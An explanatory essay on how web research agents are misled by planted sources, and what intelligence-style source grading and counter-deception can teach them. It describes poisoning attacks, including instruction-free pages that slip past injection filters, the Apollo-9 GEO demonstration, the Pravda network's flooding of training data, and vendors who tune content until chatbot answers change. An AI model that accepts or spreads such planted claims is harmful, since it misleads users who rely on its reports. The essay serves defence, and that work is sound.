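# Source grading and deception detection for AI research agents: what intelligence practice teaches

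## Research agents, planted sources and the intelligence parallel

A research agent is a language model that plans a search, reads web pages over many rounds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one under the name Deep Research. These agents can read hundreds of pages in a few minutes, and the user will never read most of them. Anyone who can put a page in front of the agent can therefore influence what the user believes. A planted source is a page, post or edit placed to lead a reader or an agent to a conclusion its author wants.

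Intelligence services have worked under similar conditions since at least the Second World War. They depend on people they cannot fully check, some of whom work for the other side. They have developed procedures for grading sources, tracing a claim to its origin, checking whether two confirmations come from the same source, and testing for deception. How much of this an AI research agent can use depends on how such agents work and what their opponents do.

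### How a research agent works

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a research agent's work into four stages: retrieval, planning, weighing evidence and writing the report. Outside content enters all four by different routes.

In retrieval, the agent queries a search engine and fetches some of the pages in the results. It controls neither the ranking nor the pages' content. Whatever it fetches goes straight into the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next step.

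In planning, the agent breaks the question into smaller ones, writes queries for each, and decides after each round of reading whether to follow up, change direction or stop. Outsiders don't write to the plan directly, but they can influence it because each new query depends on what the agent has just read. For example, a page that calls a product important can lead the agent to search for that product.

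Next the agent filters what it has found, removes duplicates, judges credibility and settles conflicts. Luo and colleagues report that most systems have no separate procedure for judging credibility and rely on the model's implicit sense of which sources look authoritative, consistent and recent. Accepting what a bad page says is a separate failure from fetching it, and it happens at this stage.

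Finally, the agent writes a long report with citations, which make the text look checkable but can mislead. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI overviews. A reader is also unlikely to notice one false finding among dozens of correct citations in a long report.

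### Claims without instructions

Planted sources are easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command to the model inside a page, such as an instruction in invisible text to recommend a certain product. One defence against prompt injection is a filter that scans incoming pages for such commands.

A planted source contains only claims. A sentence about a wristband's battery life has the same form in a fake review as in an honest one. The fake review's sentence is false and an interested party put it there, but neither fact shows in the wording, so the filter cannot detect it.

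Luo and colleagues tested this in 3,520 research runs in a closed copy of the web. Their planted pages contained no instructions and only introduced a made-up measure for comparing products. The attacker's product was the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports, and injection detection did not stop the attack. Ordinary prompt injection with the same budget hardly ever worked, and neither did standard promotional content. Leaving out instructions is therefore enough to get a planted page past injection detection, but not enough to make the attack succeed.

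Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* and add useful terms for what happens after an agent encounters a planted source. Endorsement, where the final answer accepts or recommends what the source claimed, counts as a failure, but exposure alone does not. Recovery means the agent first accepts the claim, then checks it and drops it before answering.

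Attackers can work from several positions. In plain words, the main ones in Luo and colleagues' list are:

- Publishing one's own pages. This takes only a website or an account. The attacker cannot set the search ranking and normally does not know what the user will ask.
- Editing pages that others already trust, such as a forum thread or an encyclopedia entry, which already rank well.
- Controlling entries in the search results, through advertising slots, a compromised search service or a malicious search tool.

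Even someone who can plant material only on their own page may be in a fairly good position, because a respectable site may host that page. In early 2024 a Swedish team invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots then started to describe the disease as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*.

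### The Apollo-9 and the Pravda network

In March 2026 the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual consumer-rights gala to show how little it takes to plant false product claims in a chatbot's answers. In CCTV's text of the segment, which Huanqiu republished as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, an industry insider buys a program for generative engine optimisation (GEO), the trade of shaping web content so that chatbots pick it up. The insider invents a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with absurd features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The program writes more than ten promotional articles and posts two of them. Two hours later the insider asks a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot, relying on one article from that morning, repeats the invented features and concludes that the band suits older users.

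The insider then posts eleven more pieces over three days: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and one user review. This time the question is a general request for health wristband recommendations, and two chatbots place the Apollo-9 near the top.

The second result is more worrying because the Apollo-9 had to displace real products to win a general recommendation, whereas a chatbot asked about an invented name can find only what the inventor wrote. The insider said the articles were varied because models need plenty of material from different angles to cross-check. The insider was therefore manufacturing the corroboration that a careful reader looks for. The case is good evidence that the method can work but poor evidence of how often it does, because CCTV staged the demonstration, did not name the chatbots and did not say how many attempts failed.

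China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes the trade as "embedding hidden instructions", which does not fit CCTV's account. The Apollo-9 articles contained false product claims but no instructions, so an injection filter would not have caught them. China Media Project also reports that GEO services on Chinese shopping sites cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan for three months.

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that recycle material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in many languages. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* reports that the network had published 5,089,708 articles by 8 August 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed more at AI systems than at human readers.

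The Pravda network's articles can reach a model in two ways. A chatbot may retrieve them while answering, which the operator can prevent by blocking the domain. A developer may also train a model on them, and the operator can't block them then. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language pages from the network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as training data, by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It is still unclear whether any model has absorbed them. DFRLab's test model was trained on data that ended in December 2023, before the network produced most of its content.

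Measurements of how well the flooding works seem to conflict. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of responses. Many outlets carried the figure, including Meduza in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). An audit the following month in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 responses. Of these, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The auditors criticised NewsGuard for relying on obscure prompts and for counting answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

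The auditors themselves attribute the citations of Pravda sites to data voids, subjects on which reliable pages are scarce and poor ones fill the search results. Almost all of the 34 answers that cited these sites were responses to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories.

Later tests fit that explanation fairly well. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, and they failed less often than ordinary search results. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), published in October, tested topics chosen for their little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested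 or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of answers on those topics.

A model that repeats such a claim does not always endorse it. Mistral presented the claims it repeated as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude reported the Russian claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers to the same question, ranging from saying there was no evidence to presenting the capture as settled fact.

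Data voids and manipulation can easily occur together, though the auditors offer voids as an alternative to manipulation. Anyone who invents a wristband or the capture of a village also creates a data void, because nobody else has written about it. Research agents may run into voids more often than chatbots do, because they split a broad question into many narrow ones.

There is also recent evidence of intent. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites to sway search engines and chatbots, including a German project of about 200,000 pages. The plans alone do not show that such sites had any effect, and a hosting company blocked at least three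 that the agency had built for Armenia.

In October 2026, researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, although most of the other topics the researchers tried failed, according to Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. A month later, the company Podqi published a test of AI chatbots that used shopping questions about some 151 brands. Risky sites, including shops that impersonated real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the shopper away.

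### What carries over from intelligence work

Research agents face many of the same problems as intelligence analysts. An agent often knows almost nothing about who wrote a page or why. Somebody may want to mislead it, and will try another method when the first stops working. The event in question has usually happened only once, so it cannot be repeated the way a chemist repeats an experiment to check a doubtful result. To find out who shelled a monastery, for example, both the analyst and the agent have to look for other traces that the shelling should have left.

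Research agents work under very different conditions from intelligence services, however. A service that doubts a human source can call the person in, ask the same question again a month later, pay for documents, arrange a polygraph test or watch the person for years. An agent cannot interview a web page, but it can read hundreds of pages in minutes, in many languages, and compare their wording line by line. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish; a chatbot found the debunking and summarised it. Methods that depend on handling a person will therefore probably transfer badly, while those that depend on comparing documents should transfer well and may even work better.

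The opponent also gains an easier way to check whether a deception has worked. In the Second World War, British deceivers relied heavily on decrypted German messages to learn whether the Germans had believed a false report. A GEO vendor can ask the chatbot. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes vendors who map how chatbots answer investors' likely questions about a listed company, then publish material to change those answers before an earnings release. They promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the tailored version. That figure is a sales pitch, but the method is sound because the vendor can keep adjusting the articles until the answer changes.

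Intelligence services check sources for both error and deception, and the two call for different procedures. Routine grading guards against error. Its best-known form is NATO's Admiralty Code, which rates the source's reliability with a letter and the claim's credibility with a number. Grading works well when mistakes are honest, because a source that has usually been right will probably be right again, and two people who report the same thing separately are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

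Counter-deception, the practice of detecting that an opponent is deliberately shaping what one sees, begins where the assumptions behind routine source grading fail. German intelligence awarded its agent Juan Pujol García the Iron Cross while he was working for the British, who called him Garbo. By the standards of routine grading, he was an excellent source. The Apollo-9 deception used the same method with less effort, relying on eleven articles instead of years of reporting. Against an opponent, the useful questions are who would gain if the reader accepted the claim, and whether that party could have produced everything that seems to support it.

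An agent needs both source grading and deception detection, though probably not in equal amounts. Many bad pages are presumably careless or out of date. Luo and colleagues count failures with no attacker among the threats because they do the same harm and some of the same defences help. An agent that distrusts everything will also throw away the only honest report on a neglected subject, since it looks very much like a page planted in a data void. It seems sensible to grade every source and reserve the slower deception tests for claims that the conclusion depends on and that somebody stands to profit from.

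## Grading the source and the claim separately

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty Code, which grades the source with a letter and the claim with a number, during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited the code to its director, John Godfrey. The US Army later adopted the same scales, and NATO doctrine still uses them.

The Code keeps two grades because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and a known liar can report something true. With a single grade, a reader cannot distinguish a strange claim made by a trusted source from a plausible claim made by a dubious one, and the two need different checks.

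### The two scales

The letter rates the source's reliability, meaning how much trust the source deserves in general. The analyst judges it from the source's record, competence and access to the events. The labels below are NATO's, and the explanations follow a US Army field manual.

| Letter | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubts about the source, which has always been right so far |
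| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; mostly right so far |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts; has been right before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Serious doubts, although it has been right before |
| E | Unreliable | Neither trustworthy nor competent, with a record of bad information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Too little information about the source to say |

The number stands for information credibility, or how likely this one claim is to be true. The analyst judges it from the claim's content and from what other sources report.

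| Number | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm it, and it is logical and fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation, but logical and in line with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; fairly logical and agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | No confirmation; possible but not logical, with nothing else on the subject |
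| 5 | Improbable | Not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for a judgment |

An analyst who receives a possibly true claim from a completely reliable source grades it A3. Often a different analyst, who never dealt with the source, then has to decide how much weight to give that grade.

The main rule is that the letter and the number must not influence each other. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on evaluating human sources, describes an intelligence failure in each direction. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories without asking how plausible the story was. In 1973, Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack, because the warning did not fit what analysts already believed.

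The rule is harder to follow than it looks, because an analyst who has nothing else to go on can only expect a report to be as accurate as its source usually is, as Samet (1975) pointed out in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. A workable reading of the rule is that the number should reflect everything except who made the claim: whether it makes sense, how it fits with other information and who else has reported it.

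F and 6 come last on their scales, but they mean that there is no basis for judging the source or the claim. E is a worse grade than F because it describes a source that has been wrong before. A first report from a new witness on a new subject is graded F6 and may well be true.

The layout encourages people to misread the grade F as a step below E. Samet asked 37 US Army captains which number they would expect beside each letter. Most thought the two grades were related, and on average this group thought a report from an F source was more than twice as likely to be graded 5, "improbable", as 1, "confirmed".

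The misreading would be harmful on the web, where most sources would get an F. Samet also saw the opposite danger, that analysts can use F and 6 to avoid difficult judgments. An agent should therefore treat F as a reason to find out more about the source, at least when its conclusion depends on that source.

### How people use the grades

In 1968 the Army researcher James Baker and two colleagues published a field study of the Code. They examined every message that two divisions filed during seven days of an exercise (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969, *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*). When officers had to write a report on plain paper instead of the standard form, they left the grades out.

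According to Samet, the letter and number matched in rank, from A1, B2 and C3 down to F6, in 87% of the reports that did carry grades. B2 alone accounted for 74%.

Some matching is expected, because good sources bring more true reports. The 74% is harder to defend, since a grade that three-quarters of reports share does little to separate good reports from bad ones. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that graders choose B2 because it is safe. It presents the report as worth having, without making the grader look naive if the report turns out to be false.

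Baker's group then tried flow charts that led officers to a grade through yes-or-no questions. The charts made officers neither faster nor more accurate. Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence officers had no time for such a scheme. Time matters less for an agent, but the lack of any gain in accuracy suggests that the scales themselves were part of the problem. In a related test, students on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors' number 49% of the time, and with the letter much less often.

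Samet's captains were finishing a career course for intelligence officers, and they did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they had to say how likely an event was if a report of it carried a given grade. These are their average answers for all 25 combinations that leave out F and 6:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
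| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

The captains marked a report down about as much for one step down in credibility (the number) as for two steps down in reliability (the letter). A confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1) scored 75%, while an improbable claim from a completely reliable source (A5) scored 38%. The Code doesn't specify how to weigh the two grades.

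The averages also hide wide disagreement among the captains. When they judged each grade alone, their estimates of the chance that a report was true ranged from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". They agreed much more on how to rank combinations of grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In another task, the captains saw two reports with different grades, each predicting an attack on a different camp, and said which attack was more likely. In about a third of cases, a captain's choice either contradicted the probabilities they had assigned to those grades or was between two grades they had given equal probabilities. Only 10 of the 37 captains treated the letter and number as independent, as the manual required, and 24 told Samet that they could not truly judge the two separately.

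More recently, researchers have tested whether clashing grades cause the inconsistency. In 2023 David Mandel and colleagues reported that small samples of analysts gave more consistent answers when letter and number agreed (A1 or E5) than when they clashed (A5 or E1). A larger follow-up tested this on 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw only the codes, with no report attached, and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most of these questions twice.

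The follow-up did not support the 2023 finding. The 2023 scoring formula tended to produce larger errors for ratings near the middle of the scale, where clashing codes usually fall. With a new formula, answers were steadiest for mild mismatches such as A3 and C1. Among the analysts, they were least steady when the letter and number agreed completely. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, they found much the same pattern.

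The new formula is slightly biased against extreme ratings, so it does not settle the matter either. A fairer test compares clashing codes with C3, whose two grades agree but which also gets middling ratings. In the 2023 data, answers were clearly more consistent for C3 than for E1, but not clearly more consistent than for A5. It is therefore still unclear whether clashing grades make people less consistent.

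In the follow-up, participants gave the letter and number roughly equal weight when judging how accurate the information was, although the analysts rated E1 above A5. When they judged how trustworthy the *information* was, the letter counted for more. The wording of the question can therefore change which grade dominates. If a model behaves the same way, asking it whether a page is trustworthy may produce a judgment of the publisher rather than the claim, so it is safer to ask how likely the claim is to be true.

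Analysts and members of the public also behaved similarly, even though 62% of the analysts already knew the scales and only 13% of the public did. Familiarity with the scales seems to help little, at least when people see the grades without the graded reports.

### Faults in the design

The Code's labels are vague, and it also has no rule for combining the two grades, so nobody can say whether B3 should count for more than C2. The captains' 67% and 74% are only averages of their private guesses.

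*From Unreliable Sources* traces the problem to the Code listing both grades without combining them. In probability terms, the number corresponds roughly to how likely the claim was before the report arrived, and the letter to how likely the source was to make this report if the claim is true. To get the probability that the claim is true, an analyst has to multiply the two and then divide by the overall probability of the report.

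Suppose a forum user writes that a company has quietly recalled a product. The agent thinks the user is eight times as likely to write this if the recall happened as if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is eight. If the agent put the chance of a recall at 2% beforehand, the post raises the odds from 1:49 to 8:49, or about 14%. If the agent started at 50%, the same post raises the chance to 89%. The source is equally good in both cases, but the claim still needs checking in the first and is fairly safe in the second.

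The number scale also mixes up confirmation and truth. Grade 1 depends on how many independent sources report a claim, while grades 2 to 5 depend mostly on how well it fits with other information. Samet asked what an analyst should do when a few sources confirm one another on something highly improbable, which the scale doesn't specify. A true claim that only one person was in a position to observe can never get a 1. It is also possible for a false claim to get a 1 if someone arranges several reports that look independent, as the inventor of the Apollo-9 wristband did with eleven articles. NATO's 2016 edition made the confusion worse by relabeling grade 1 "completely credible", which hides that the grade was meant to depend on confirmation.

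For an agent with opponents, the Code's most serious gap is that it has no grade for a source that lies on purpose. E covers any source with a bad record, whatever the cause. Careless sources err in different directions, so their mistakes partly cancel out when an analyst compares several of them, but a liar's false claims all point the same way, and the liar will mix them with true ones to protect the record. The Germans would have given the double agent Garbo an A or a B. The researcher Benjamin Icard has proposed a grid that classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content as true, indeterminate or false. An analyst using it still has to discover the dishonesty, but can record a suspicion of it.

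### Simpler schemes

Police forces have tried to repair some of these faults by shortening the scales. British police long used a form called 5x5x5, with five grades for the source, five for the information and five codes for who could see it. They later moved to 3x5x2, which grades the source as reliable, untested or not reliable and has only two handling codes, for sharing with or without conditions.

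The five information grades are based mainly on how the source knows the information. Three are for information the source knows directly, knows indirectly with corroboration, or knows indirectly without corroboration. The other two are for information whose basis the officer cannot establish and information the officer suspects is false. It is easier to establish how a source came to know something than how likely it is to be true. Grading on this basis also suits the web well, because many pages only repeat what others have published.

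The short source scale loses some detail, because a source that is nearly always right gets the same grade as one that is right most of the time. The form also uses numbers for sources and letters for information, the reverse of the Admiralty order. A police 2B means an untested source with corroborated second-hand information, which is very different from an Admiralty B2.

Europol, the EU's police agency, uses a 4x4 grid. Its source grades are A, B, C and X, where X means that nobody can assess the source. Using a letter outside the alphabetical sequence is a simple way to prevent the misreading of F. The information grades are 1 for information whose accuracy is not in doubt, 2 for first-hand knowledge, 3 for corroborated hearsay, and 4 for hearsay that nobody can corroborate. The grid has no grade for information that is probably false, so an absurd claim from someone who says they saw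 it has no obvious place.

Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires American intelligence agencies to describe sources in words. Analysts note factors such as the source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, and whether deception is possible. A sentence can explain that a source was well placed but had a grudge, which a letter grade cannot do. But descriptions take longer to write and read, and software cannot easily sort or compare them.

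### Codes or probabilities

Irwin and Mandel would replace the standard codes altogether, because they argue that the codes hide an analyst's subjective judgment more than they guide it. In their scheme, the analyst estimates the probability that the information is accurate, works more closely with the person who collected it, and revises the estimate as new information arrives. Flexible guidelines, suited to the kind of source and the circumstances, would replace the single scale.

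Samet had reached a similar conclusion in 1975. He wanted one figure for each report's chance of being true, with the source's record kept separately and updated. In *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (1973), Brown and Shuford gave what may be the best practical reason for using probabilities, which is that they can be scored. If an analyst gives 70% to a hundred claims, about seventy should be true, and a manager can check whether they were, whereas no outcome can show that a B2 grade was wrong. But Samet warned that it could be very hard to get people to assign probabilities that match how often reports prove true.

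There is still a case for keeping the codes. A reader can't tell from a bare 70% whether a trusted source made an odd claim or a stranger made a plausible one. That difference matters most when a source turns out to be working for an opponent, because someone then has to find and reassess every claim that relied on that source. The codes also rely on ranking, which people do fairly well. Samet's captains agreed much more on the order of the grades than on their exact meaning. A probability can also look more precise than it is. An agent can easily print 63% for a page whose author it knows nothing about, where a grade of F would show that the source's reliability can't be judged.

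A research agent should probably record all three: a letter, a number and a probability, with a sentence of reasons. Filling in all three would have slowed an officer in the field, but it takes an agent very little time. The probability goes into the conclusion, and the two grades help a person see where it came from.

### Grading four web pages

Before an agent can assign a letter to a web page, it has to decide whether it is grading the reliability of the domain, the author or the single contribution. A good rule is to grade whoever decided to publish the words. That is the organisation if its staff check everything on the site, or the account holder if anyone can post. When anyone can post, the site's reputation counts for very little. For example, the preprint server that hosted the bixonimania papers had not vouched for their contents.

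Surface features are a poor substitute for a source's track record. *From Unreliable Sources* criticises an earlier proposal to grade tweets by measures such as the author's follower count, posting frequency and grammatical mistakes. An articulate conspiracy theorist with a large following would score well on these measures. A domain's age can also mislead, since anyone can buy an old domain that its owner has let lapse.

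Suppose a user asks whether a certain portable heater is safe, and the agent finds four pages.

| Page | Claim | Whose record sets the letter | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's notice | The regulator has ordered a recall | The regulator | A2 |
| Long-standing newspaper | The maker knew of the fault before launch | The newsroom | B3 |
| Forum comment | The plug melted after two weeks | The account | F2 |
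| Month-old review site | Nobody has ever reported a fault | The site | F5 |

The regulator gets an A for its own decisions, once the agent has checked that the notice is on the regulator's real site. If the notice also summarises customers' complaints, those need their own grades. The recall gets only a 2, because the newspaper's report relies on the notice and so is not independent confirmation. That grade is absurdly low for the most certain fact in the set. Samet's captains gave A2 an average probability of 86%, but a regulator can hardly be wrong about whether it has ordered a recall. Cases like this are why the codes need a probability beside them, and here the agent should write something like 99%.

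The newspaper's B covers its staff reporting, but not sponsored articles or guest columns on the same domain. Here the claim comes from an unnamed former employee, so the B means that the paper probably reported the employee's account accurately. The agent grades the employee as a separate source and assigns an F, even though the reporter may know the person well. The claim gets a 3 because it is plausible and agrees with part of what the agent has read. If the paper had published internal emails, the number could improve while the letter stayed the same.

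The forum account has never posted anything else, so it gets an F, however well regarded the forum is. Its claim is specific and fits the recall, so the claim gets a 2. An agent that marked down every claim from an unknown source would lose a useful first-hand report. But a rival manufacturer could also have written the comment. The Code has no place to record that possibility, so the agent should note separately who would gain from the claim.

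The review site gets an F because it is too new to have a record. If it earns a commission on every heater it sells, it has a motive to mislead, but an E would require a history of false reports. Its claim gets a 5 because the recall notice contradicts it. The agent should settle both grades before it lets the 5 affect the letter. Otherwise it repeats the habit Baker found in the field exercise, where one grade followed the other. The false claim then becomes the first entry in the site's record and counts against the letter the next time the agent encounters the site.

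## Using a source's track record, and how deceivers build one

A source's record is useful only if the agent can use it to work out how far the next report should change its conclusion. The likelihood ratio measures this, and was eight for the forum post about a quiet product recall.

Suppose a trade newsletter prints a true rumour of a factory closure with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine. If the chance of a closure was 50% beforehand, a report in the newsletter raises it to 90%.

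The share of a source's reports that prove right is not enough to work out its likelihood ratio. If 90% of rumoured closures in a trade really happen, a newsletter that prints every rumour will be right 90% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is still only one, because it is as likely to print a false rumour as a true one. The agent also needs to know what share of false rumours the newsletter printed. Sources rarely list the rumours they left out, so the agent will usually have to estimate this.

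### Adding the chance of control

A controlled source is one that an opponent directs, whether or not the source knows it. The CIA's *Observations on Double Agent* likewise counts people as double agents if one service manipulates them without their knowledge. It excludes fabricators, who invent reports for their own profit.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody controls the newsletter and would have had it print this report whatever the truth. The sum then has two parts:

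- If the factory is closing, the report appears with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92.
- If it isn't, the report appears with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

The ratio falls from nine to 0.92/0.28, or about 3.3, and the chance of a closure falls from 90% to about 77%. Nearly all of the drop is due to the second line, where a false report has become almost three times as likely.

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities that the source is controlled. The last column gives the ratio for a source that never makes a mistake when nobody controls it.

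| Chance of control | Newsletter's ratio | Belief, from even odds | Ratio for a flawless source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% | No limit |
| 5% | 6.2 | 86% | 20 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 77% | 5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% | 2 |

The limit in the last column is one divided by the chance that an opponent controls the source. If that chance is 20%, even a flawless source can't raise a 50% probability above 83%. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, the agent gains little from a more accurate source and much more from one that an opponent would struggle to control.

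An opponent who would send the report only if it were false does more harm. The newsletter's ratio then drops to 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6. If the agent knew for certain that such an opponent controlled the source, the report would be evidence against the claim.

Accuracy alone can't lower the 20% chance that an opponent controls the newsletter. Suppose its last ten reports were all true. An honest source that is right nine times in ten has a 35% chance of such a run, while an opponent who knows the facts can produce one every time. Taken literally, the perfect run raises the chance of control from 20% to about 42%. A careful opponent would add a few ordinary mistakes, and the record would then be no evidence either way.

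True reports are better evidence of a source's honesty when they hurt the opponent. If an honest source is five times as likely as a controlled one to send a particular damaging report, receiving it cuts the chance that the source is controlled from 20% to about 5%. But it is hard to know which reports really hurt the opponent.

### How Britain ran Germany's spies

During the Second World War, the British security service, MI5, turned captured and volunteer German agents and kept them reporting to Germany. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the Twenty Committee (XX in Roman numerals, a double cross). In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), which he wrote as an internal report in 1945, he claims that Britain "actively ran and controlled" German espionage on its own soil between 1940 and 1944.

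The committee met weekly from January 1941 to decide what the agents could tell the Germans. An agent trained in aeronautics could not ignore a question about an aircraft without losing credibility, so the committee weighed the harm of each true answer against the trust it would earn. Every message needed written approval. The committee also kept the agents from contradicting one another on important facts and from sounding too much alike.

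As far as possible, the agents did what they claimed to have done. If the Germans asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and looked around as cautiously as a real spy would. Masterman's rule was that a lie would "only be believed if it rests on a firm foundation of previous truth".

According to Masterman, MI5 established many of its agents without giving away anything especially secret. One way was to send valuable information too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo reported by letter that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5's *Agent GARBO* explains that the letter was postmarked well before the landings but timed to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans regretted the delay and called his last reports "magnificent". Anyone counting true reports would have credited Garbo with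 this one, although it did the Allies no harm.

### Garbo and the D-Day deception

Garbo had first offered his services to the British, who rebuffed him three times. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to send him to London as a spy. Instead he went to Lisbon and made up reports that he claimed to be sending from England, using a guidebook, reference works and magazines. In one he wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything "for a litre of wine", which his German handlers apparently did not find odd.

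MI5 took over Garbo's case in 1942. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* notes that the letters' subjects included an imaginary network of caves in southern England. MI5 cites the official history's judgement that the Germans in Spain received so much from Garbo that they stopped trying to get other spies into Britain. A research agent could make the same mistake if it stops searching once one prolific source has answered all its questions.

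By the spring of 1944 the Allies could not hide that they would land somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk. They designed their deception plan, Fortitude, to make the Germans expect the landing later than planned and further east, in the Pas de Calais. Once the Allies had landed in Normandy, the agents would present that attack as the first, with a heavier one to follow.

Masterman reasoned that German staff officers would ignore a spy's guesses about the target and draw their own conclusions from facts. The agents therefore reported where particular units were and what insignia they wore. Together these details described a large army group of real and invented formations in south-east England, opposite Calais. False radio traffic and dummy landing craft supported the story. The Allies later captured a German map of British forces, dated 15 May 1944, that included the invented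 formations. Much of the information on it came from Garbo and another agent, Brutus.

MI5 arranged for Garbo to warn the Germans by radio at three in the morning on the night of the invasion, when the warning could do little harm. The German operator missed the appointment, but Garbo still got credit for trying, and he complained bitterly about the operator's negligence. On 9 June he sent a long message arguing that Normandy was a diversion, because the army group in the south-east had not moved. According to MI5, the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August.

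Nobody can say how much of this was Garbo's doing. Hitler had thought Calais the likeliest target all along, so the false reports only had to support an existing belief. Masterman thought it pointless to divide the credit between the agents and the false radio traffic.

### How the Germans graded their agents

MI5 tracked its agents' standing with the Germans through the questions the Germans asked, the money they paid, remarks at meetings and secret intelligence. By early 1944 the Germans thought most highly of Garbo and an agent called Tricycle. Their relative standing rose and fell, and Masterman suspected that this depended partly on what each agent's German handler claimed about him.

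The handlers had good reason to make large claims for their agents. Any officer of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, could recruit and run his own agents, and his prestige and probably his income depended on their reputation. When Berlin doubted an agent, the handler became his chief defender. Masterman also noted that the Germans often passed on reports without grading them, so even an agent of low standing could help confirm a detail.

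The Germans kept trusting Garbo after his most important prediction failed. The attack he had predicted on Calais had still not come when they told him of his Iron Cross on 29 July 1944. A research agent could make the same kind of mistake if the model that has built half a report on a source also keeps that source's track record. It would probably be safer to have a model that has not seen the draft check the record separately.

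### The Cuban doubles

In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer based in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and defected. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was working for Fidel Castro, according to Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*. Coffey's *Castro's Secrets* (2012), a review of a book by the former intelligence officer Brian Latell, puts the number of double agents at more than four dozen.

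Castro's government then exposed its own network. From 6 July, Cuban television broadcast a six-part series with film of American diplomats picking up bags in the woods outside Havana. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a press conference held by ten people who said they were double agents. One said the CIA had awarded him a commendation medal.

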